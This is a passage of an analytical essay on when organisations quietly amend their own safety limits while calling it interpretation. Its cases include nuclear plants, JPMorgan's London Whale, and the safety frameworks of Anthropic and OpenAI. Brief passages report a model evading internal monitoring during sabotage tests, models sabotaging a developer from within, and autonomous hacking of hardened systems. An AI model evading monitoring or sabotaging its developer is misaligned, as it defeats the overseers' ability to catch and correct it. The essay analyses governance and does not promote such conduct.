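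Limerick's operator had evaluated its edit under section 50.59 and concluded that it needed no approval. The NRC found the evaluation inadequate because the new explanation required a change to the specification itself. The edit passes the timing test, since the operator made it before the maintenance began, but an early edit can still be an amendment rather than a clarification. This one fails on wording, because a supply that cannot reach the equipment is hard to call operable, and on direction, because it let the plant run with less backup.

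### When the regulator is the one changing the rule

The regulator can also get this wrong, as it did at Byron, a plant in Illinois. Most US plants have a programme that lets operators decide how often to test certain equipment. The NRC approved the method for setting these intervals when it added the programme to each plant's licence. Byron's operator, Exelon, used the method to change 14 test intervals, and the NRC issued a violation because Exelon had not also evaluated the changes under section 50.59.

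Exelon appealed the violation, and the NRC's regional office rejected the appeal. The industry's trade association then took up the case in a letter and at a public meeting. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* reports that on 20 July 2018 the NRC acknowledged that its position was wrong and withdrew the violation. More than 270 changes across the industry would otherwise have needed the extra evaluation.

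The less demanding reading was probably correct. The operators had already obtained their amendment when the NRC approved the programme, and a second evaluation of each interval would have repeated much of the work. But this account comes from the winning side, and NEI overstates the point when it describes the intervals as free of NRC oversight, because inspectors can still check whether an operator followed the approved method. The case also suggests that a reading is more likely to be accepted when a whole industry argues for it than when one operator does.

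NEI had complained for years that NRC staff changed requirements and called it interpretation. In a 2008 list of examples, NEI describes an application to raise the power of the Browns Ferry reactors in Alabama. The operator calculated that a control rod accident would heat the fuel to 234 calories per gram, well below the 280 that its licensing documents allowed. NRC staff instead applied a limit of 230, taken from a paper in an industry journal and unpublished internal documents. The NRC later published the lower limit in its guidance.

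A limit of 280 cannot mean 230, so this was an amendment, though a conservative one. In 1997 the NRC had criticised an operator for doing the same thing by writing safer shutdown settings into an interpretation of its licence. The staff may well have been right about the physics, but the operator could not have known the new limit before it applied.

### Millstone: when practice changes and the text does not

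Staff at the Millstone plant in Connecticut departed from the safety report for Unit 1 without anyone announcing a clarification or an amendment. The report treated moving about a third of the fuel into the storage pool as the normal way to refuel, and moving all of it as an exception, but staff routinely moved all of it. Time magazine reported in March 1996 that they had sometimes begun 65 hours after shutdown, when they should have waited 250. Because they moved more fuel, and moved it while it was hotter, they put a greater load on the pool's cooling system than the report had assumed.

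Time magazine put the cost of replacement electricity at about $500,000 a day, so starting 185 hours early would save up to $3.9 million per refuelling. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed the discrepancy in 1992 and spent more than a year pressing his managers to report it before he went to the NRC. The NRC's own staff had known about the practice and let it continue.

The NRC amended the licence in November 1995 to permit full unloading, so the practice could be acceptable with the right analysis and controls. The operator should have done that analysis before changing its routine. All three Millstone reactors were out of service by the end of March 1996 as wider problems emerged, and Unit 1 never restarted. In 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, then its largest, for many violations across the site.

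Millstone led the NRC to re-examine section 50.59. The old version required approval if a change "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident, which taken literally covers any increase. Operators had followed industry guidance that tolerated negligible increases. In 1999 the NRC amended the rule to permit minimal increases without approval. This brought the text closer to the operators' practice, but through a formal process in which the public could comment.

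### JPMorgan: the same limit with a new measure

An organisation can also keep its limit and its practice the same but change how it measures compliance. In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest trades the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

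The office had a limit of $95 million on its value at risk, meaning the daily loss it expected to exceed on only one day in twenty. In January its value at risk rose above that limit. The office's trades also pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new model, which reduced the office's measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio was no safer.

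The office had been $37 million over its limit and was now $29 million under it. If the new model halved the result for any similar portfolio, the traders could build one that the old model would have measured at:

95 × (132 ÷ 66) = $190 million

The limit had in effect doubled, although the stated figure was still $95 million. To keep the effective limit unchanged, the bank would have had to cut the figure to $47.5 million.

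The traders kept buying, and the face value of the portfolio's net positions grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The model was only one cause of the loss, because managers also tolerated breaches of other limits. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in four months.

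The bank had a case for a new model. Its staff had begun work on one in 2011 and believed that the old one overstated the risk. If they were right, a lower figure was more accurate. But the bank approved the new model in a hurry while the office was over its limit, and the model contained errors. In one spreadsheet, a formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, that gives 4.8% instead of 9.5%, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The bank returned to the old model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

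JPMorgan's change passes the wording test if the test is applied only to the limit, so the tests must also cover how the limited quantity is measured. Section 50.59 does this for reactors by placing restrictions on changing the calculation methods in the safety report.

### Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy

AI developers have amended their frameworks often. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and the latest, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The changelog at the end lets readers test each revision.

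| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Evaluations due every six months, not three; tests no longer fixed in advance; new threshold for AI research ability | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; promise to define the next level's tests early dropped | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Lower |
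| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to hold back inadequately protected models dropped; regular risk reports added | Lower on stopping, higher on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded | Little change, according to Anthropic |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can request outside reviews | Higher |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Unclear |
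| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again; fewer staff must receive unredacted risk reports | Mostly lower |

Anthropic's labels for changes to its safety policy do not always match the changes. One entry in the 2024 changelog begins with the word "Clarified" but also records that Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which outsiders train a copy on a model's answers. The same year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Its notes on the policy's updates still say that the new version "clarifies the ambiguous definition" of the interval between evaluations and extends it to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The new version did clarify the rule by defining the interval, but it also amended the rule by doubling the interval from three months.

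The review also found that Anthropic had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy, although one could read an ambiguous passage as requiring it to update the policy first. Anthropic believed the new tests were better and promised to clear up ambiguities proactively in future. Few organisations volunteer such an admission, and outsiders would have struggled to find the problem.

#### The security standard of May 2025

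Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard against the theft of model weights. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only one kind of insider, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised" employee. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, eight days after version 2.2 took effect.

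Anthropic called this change a minor revision to a footnote rather than a clarification, and printed the old exclusion beside the new one. "Revision" was accurate, because a text that excludes one narrow group cannot reasonably be read as excluding wider ones too. The change lowered the requirement shortly before Anthropic had to meet it.

Anthropic gave a reason for each danger that the standard addresses. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without its protections, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) than from theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For AI research ability, the concern was a model that sabotages Anthropic from within, which does not involve theft. The weapons argument has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights and posted them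 online would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model. Anthropic could reply that a spy would be more likely to keep them secret. Anthropic could have made these arguments before Opus 4 was nearly ready, when they would have been more convincing.

#### The rewritten policy of 2026

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced states, are among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

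This is plainly an amendment, and Anthropic presented it as one. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so the timing of the change counts in its favour. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones.

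GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Zvi Mowshowitz's harsher *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions. The earlier warning weakens this objection only partly, because it prepared readers for an exception when a rival behaved dangerously, and version 3.0 removed the general rule before that had happened.

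Some obligations to delay development remain. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. But Anthropic has to find the evidence that either situation exists, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

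#### What counts as doubling the pace of AI progress

"Highly capable" refers to the policy's threshold for automated AI research, so any change to that threshold changes when these duties begin. In version 3.0, one way to reach it was for AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 uses the first meaning, the rate of improvement.

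Doubling researchers' productivity can fall well short of doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain, which is the threshold. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, and this squares the gain from algorithms from three to nine while computing power still triples, the combined gain is 27-fold.

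Anthropic's choice fits the original words better, because they refer to progress, not productivity. The edit is therefore a good example of a clarification that also favours its author, since it makes the threshold harder to reach. In its update notes, Anthropic described the edit as clarifying the language without significantly changing the substance, but in the changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" meant to reflect its underlying intent.

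Version 3.4 also addressed whether AI counts as doubling the pace of progress when it only prevents a slowdown. Anthropic decided that it does not. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at the earlier rate of ninefold. The pace is double what it would have been, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating. A critic could answer that humans may lose track of research done mostly by AI even if its pace stays the same, though other parts of the policy deal with that danger.

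This revision took effect on 8 July. In its next risk report, Anthropic assessed its models as of a week later and concluded that they had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The new wording did not keep Anthropic below it for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

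#### The case for frequent revision

Developers wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the abilities they covered. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the threshold, because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. OpenAI attributed its 2025 rewrite partly to a year of experience with such frameworks.

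This is a good reason to let developers revise thresholds and tests. A developer that had to keep a meaningless test would waste effort on it, and one that could never revise its policy would promise less in the first place. But this reason applies to only some of the changes. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for reasons other than finding that the threat from insiders was hard to measure, and it gave up its unilateral commitment because of competitors.

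Anthropic's procedure for changes is fairly open. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, and California's SB 53 now legally requires it to publish changes. Anthropic also provides marked-up comparisons with the previous text for several versions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite.

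Interpreting the policy is easier than changing it, because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and the policy does not require the board to approve them. Whether a new reading goes to the board therefore depends on whether someone regards it as a change, and Anthropic has nothing like the eight criteria of section 50.59 for deciding whether it is one.

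### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI wrote an exception for careless rivals into its Preparedness Framework in advance. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The April 2025 version of the framework is still the latest published, although OpenAI announced a rewrite while assessing its Astra model.

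OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the clause as a response to changes among the leading developers.

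The framework already permits the adjustment, so using the clause would not amend the text, but it would reduce what OpenAI has to do. The clause's timing counts in its favour, because OpenAI published it without knowing which rival or model might trigger it. Because OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment, it also cannot present one as an interpretation of the ordinary rule.

Another passage weakens that protection. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards those companies use. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a rival has already raised the baseline risk, and describe this as an ordinary finding that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI might answer that it would have to use the adjustment clause for any such reduction, but the framework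 does not explain how the two passages fit together.

OpenAI also decides whether it has met the clause's conditions. A nuclear operator makes a similar judgement about minimal increases under section 50.59, but it keeps a written evaluation that inspectors can examine and overrule, as they did at Limerick. Two developers that both overrate their own safeguards could each conclude that the other is behind and lower their standards, even though the requirement to stay above the rival should in principle stop a race to the bottom. Whether the clause prevents this depends on how much evidence OpenAI shares and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

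## Deciding whether a limit has been reached

An organisation can know exactly what its limit means and still be unsure whether it has crossed that limit. Suppose the nuclear operator's engineers have agreed that a pump is defective if its flow falls below 90% of its rating. Their gauge shows 92%, but it can be wrong by three percentage points either way, so the true flow could be as low as 89%. If they cannot get a better gauge tonight, they need a rule for what to do until they can.

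A burden of proof is such a rule, because it decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the engineers have to repair a pump only once someone shows that it is below 90%, they can leave this one running, but if they have to repair it unless they can show that it is above 90%, they must start work. The Columbia investigators objected that NASA's managers had put the burden on engineers to prove the shuttle was in danger.

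AI developers are often unsure both what a limit means and whether the evidence shows it has been reached. For example, staff must decide how much help to novices is "meaningful", and then whether a score on a test of laboratory knowledge shows that a model gives that much help.

### What each burden of proof costs

Suppose a developer tests 100 models over several years, and 20 of them really are over a dangerous threshold. The tests can show that a model is over the threshold, show that it is under, or be inconclusive. These figures are invented.

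| | Tests show it is over | Inconclusive | Tests show it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 models over the threshold** | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| **80 models under the threshold** | 4 | 28 | 48 |

A developer that adds safeguards only when tests show a model is over the limit will add them to 14 models, four of which do not need them, and will miss ten dangerous models. A developer that adds safeguards unless tests show a model is under the limit will add them to 51 models, 32 of which do not need them, and will miss only one dangerous model.

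The cautious rule therefore protects nine more dangerous models but adds 28 unnecessary sets of safeguards. It is worth adopting if missing a dangerous model costs more than 28 ÷ 9, or about 3.1, times as much as safeguarding a harmless one. Suppose one unprotected dangerous model in a thousand leads to $100 billion of damage. Each miss then costs $100 million on average, and the cautious rule is worth adopting if unnecessary safeguards cost less than about $32 million per model. Safeguards that delay a popular product by several weeks could cost a large developer more than that, so the cautious rule is not necessarily better.

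The rules also give developers different financial incentives to improve their tests. Suppose the tests get worse, so that 15 of the dangerous models and 60 of the harmless ones come out as inconclusive, and the tests still wrongly clear one dangerous model and wrongly flag four harmless ones. The developer that waits for proof now acts on only eight models and misses 16 dangerous ones, while the cautious developer acts on 83. Poor tests save the first developer money but cost the second a lot, so only the second has a financial reason to build better ones. If it cannot, it will treat nearly every model as dangerous, and its designations will no longer help anyone distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

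### Precautionary designations

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a threshold as reached because the evidence cannot rule that out. Anthropic did this on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had this ability. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

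Anthropic's policy already required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could make the case that the model had not. The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was under the threshold. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3 because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

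OpenAI adopted a similar approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025, it announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold. Its models' success rate on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Two months after the announcement, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The timing was good because OpenAI had announced how it would deal with uncertainty before it had a particular model to release.

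OpenAI's framework does not require this caution, however. A score above a preset mark indicates only that a model may have reached a threshold, and OpenAI left the decision to a "holistic judgment" by its Safety Advisory Group. The framework does not specify what the group should decide if the evidence is inconclusive. It does give a reason for caution, since it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but OpenAI could stop making precautionary designations without revising it.

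OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the scoring of a test can set a burden of proof. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly in a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get an upper bound on the model's ability, which raised the score to 90%. Three of four such tests were then above their marks, and OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although it suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative.

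OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical threshold in biology. Astra scored below the preset mark on all four tests for it, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI called its marks for them preliminary. Astra fell well short on those three. It came closer on the fourth, which tested whether it could predict which variants of a viral shell will package properly, scoring 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. These results are decent evidence that Astra was below Critical, but OpenAI did not say they ruled that level out. If OpenAI had required the tests to rule it out, it might have had to apply the framework's rule for Critical models, which is much more disruptive than the rule for High ones.

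### Astra and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

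Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not include that standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical.

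On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It introduced stricter isolation and encryption, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

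The framework uses the word "halt", but journalists described its requirement in milder terms. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the framework requires OpenAI to "slow down" Astra's development until it has the right safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described a commitment to pausing development.

On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads, but OpenAI said some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements and was continuing. It is unclear how much of the pause was a response to Astra's abilities, because OpenAI also attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI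 told reporters the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

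#### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests in which its experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

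The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

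A company that wanted to avoid concluding it had reached the limit could have argued from these results that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, or that only Irregular's fully hardened targets count as "hardened". OpenAI instead chose a conservative reading, which counts in its favour. But it had less to lose from that choice on 1 September than on 7 August, because by September it had restarted its largest run and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

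### Whether partial pauses amounted to a halt

OpenAI can argue that it was not obliged to halt in August. Its framework requires additional safeguards during the development of any model that has reached the Critical threshold or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, but the instruction to halt appears only beside the threshold itself. On this reading, a model that might be Critical needs more protection, which Astra received, and OpenAI must halt only once it finds that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI already had its new safeguards when it made that finding.

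The purpose of the clause also supports OpenAI's reading. The clause is meant to keep a model from attacking other systems, or being stolen, before the company knows how to contain it. Pausing every activity that falls short of the new controls removes much of that danger. A complete halt could even make containment harder, because staff have to run Astra to test whether monitoring catches it. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved paused workloads to the more secure systems.

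However, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If the same burden of proof applies at Critical, the duty to halt began on 7 August. Some of Astra's training continued after that, so OpenAI did not halt development. That training may have been safe, but the framework makes no exception for work done under stricter controls, unless those controls already met the Critical standard.

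It is hard to tell whether they did, because the duty ends when OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could mean no more than writing them down. On 7 August it published a short list of measures. On 18 August it reported that it had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them. On 1 September it said that safeguards for a model like Astra must stop malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. A lenient reader could take any of these statements as the specification, but a stricter one would expect a standard for checking the safeguards, such as the appendix provides, at least by example, for High.

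Without such a standard, outsiders can't judge whether Astra's safeguards are good enough, even though they can see how well the safeguards perform. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitoring, one of the main safeguards, when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI may have set out a fuller standard in its internal safeguards report, but it published only a summary.

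A partial pause is not a halt in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's best defence is that its duty to halt had not yet begun in August, which is defensible because the framework is unclear about the burden of proof. Its position on the missing Critical standard is weaker. OpenAI could have ended the duty by adopting a standard, but it resumed the large run and released the model without publishing one.

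#### The update that did not come first

OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before this point, but it published no new version before the release. This did not strictly break a promise, because OpenAI had only predicted an update. However, that prediction was the justification for leaving the Critical standard blank, and OpenAI had 16 months to fill it in.

OpenAI had a reason not to rush the rewrite in August. If it had written a Critical standard in three weeks, with Astra's release pending, people could have suspected it of fitting the standard to the safeguards it already had. But that was also a reason to write the standard earlier, before OpenAI knew which model it would apply to.

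Outside reaction was mostly about whether the pause was a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said it was, and argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, saw a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but warned that the length of such pauses would depend partly on market pressure. Axios added that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Neither Toner nor Freedman judged the pause against the clause on halting. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more relevant to that clause, having complained earlier that the framework was not "much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

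### The British test of Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that support OpenAI's rating. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to obtain a protected form of an administrator's password for the research systems. The institute gave them this objective and no hints.

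GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute regards the behaviour as support for OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

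The result is most relevant to the second condition for Critical, which requires new strategies against hardened targets when the model is given only a high-level goal. It is weaker evidence for the first, because the test used one simulated network and that condition refers to "many" real critical systems. The network was also easier to attack than intended, because a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though not login credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no security team was watching for intruders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof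 that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The test probably also understates what the models can do, because the institute did not try larger budgets or have a person steer them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute believes the models' abilities probably exceed what it observed, and that it had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

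This evidence came almost three months after Astra's release and almost four months after OpenAI first said it could not rule out Critical capability. If OpenAI had waited for an outside body to show that Astra had crossed the threshold, it would have released the model under its rules for High. The test also offers some support for OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol as only High, which experts questioned after that model took part in the Hugging Face attack. But a model that fails one test may pass another, so the support is limited.

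### Strict about the threshold, lenient about the response

A developer can be cautious in deciding that a model has reached a threshold and lenient in deciding what follows. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on incomplete evidence, but read its rule on misalignment safeguards as not requiring them for that model. With Astra, it acted on the mere possibility of Critical capability but did not stop all development. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution eight days after excluding more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard.

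A developer that is cautious in deciding whether a limit has been reached can lose the benefit by being lenient about what it must do next. In the invented example, the cautious developer added safeguards to 19 of the 20 dangerous models. If it read its duties so loosely that the safeguards removed only half the danger, the effect would equal full safeguards on 9.5 models. A developer that waited for proof and then applied full safeguards would cover ten dangerous models and burden far fewer harmless ones.

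A precautionary designation is also easier for outsiders to notice than a lenient response. A company can announce in one sentence that it is treating a model as Critical. Outsiders have to compare several announcements with the framework, and know which training runs continued, to find out whether the company then did everything the designation requires. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has more reason to be strict about the designation than about the response.

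Some leniency is justified, though. In the example, 32 of the 51 models that the cautious developer flagged were harmless. If every flag meant a complete halt, the developer would often stop work needlessly, and its staff would be tempted to find that the evidence did rule the danger out. Staff could be more willing to report a suspicion if it led to a lighter response than a confirmed finding.

However, the developer should decide on the lighter response in advance. When a US nuclear operator declares a pump inoperable, its licence already sets the required action and the deadline for repair. OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards for a model that may soon reach Critical, but the company decided what those were only when it had Astra. In November, OpenAI reported that it had since held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also now requires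 a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. If the framework included the standards for those reviews, outsiders could judge whether OpenAI had waited long enough.

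## Whose reading counts in law

Suppose the nuclear operator promises to repair defective pumps "promptly" and then takes three weeks to repair one. The regulator reads "promptly" as within a week and wants to fine the operator, which says it meant before the next inspection. A US court could accept the regulator's reading, or excuse the operator because the operator's reading was reasonable. It could also interpret the unclear word against the operator because the operator chose it, or ask what people who heard the promise would have understood. Judges and agencies developed these approaches for regulations, contracts and advertisements, and none fits a safety limit that a company wrote for itself and a state later made binding.

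### The agency's reading

Federal courts sometimes accept an agency's interpretation of its own unclear regulation. Lawyers call this Auer deference, after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), in which the Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's reading of its own rules and ruled against St Louis police officers who had claimed overtime pay. At the time, courts followed the agency's reading unless it was plainly wrong or contradicted the regulation.

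In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept but narrowed the doctrine that judges defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. The Department of Veterans Affairs had refused disability benefits to James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, in 1983. It granted them in 2006 but would not pay for the earlier years. Kisor's claim to back payments depended on whether newly found service records were "relevant" under the department's regulation, and the department read that word narrowly. The Court told judges to use every ordinary tool of interpretation first, and to consider deferring only if the regulation is still ambiguous. Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, official and based on its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's considered judgement, which excludes positions adopted for a lawsuit or readings that unfairly surprise people. When the case returned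 to the lower court, it ruled against Kisor without deferring, because it found the word clear enough.

Justice Elena Kagan gave an intuitive reason for courts to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule: "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." That reason alone would also support deference to OpenAI's reading of its Preparedness Framework, but agencies differ from OpenAI in that Congress gives them the power to make rules, elected officials supervise them, and they do not usually profit from a lenient reading. The legal scholar John Manning warned in 1996 that even agencies have a reason to write vaguely and choose a meaning later when they interpret their own rules.

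OpenAI would struggle to meet the conditions in *Kisor* if a court applied them to a company. It announced its reading of the misalignment rule only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the release depended on that reading, so a judge could easily see the reading as a convenient position.

Courts do defer to some private companies. Under *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), judges defer to the administrator of an employee benefit plan if the plan gives it discretion to interpret the terms. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that judges reviewing an administrator's decision must weigh the conflict of interest that arises when the administrator both decides claims and pays them. The administrator in that case, an insurer, had encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to persuade the Social Security Administration that she could not work. The insurer received most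 of the money she won, then decided that she could work. The Court upheld a ruling in her favour.

AI developers have given themselves similar discretion. Anthropic lets its Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls on what its policy means, and OpenAI relies on the "holistic judgment" of its Safety Advisory Group. Both companies could cite these provisions in court. But the benefit-plan cases come from trust law, and a judge might doubt that a state which orders a company to obey its own framework also meant to let the company decide what the framework requires.

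### The regulated party's reasonable reading

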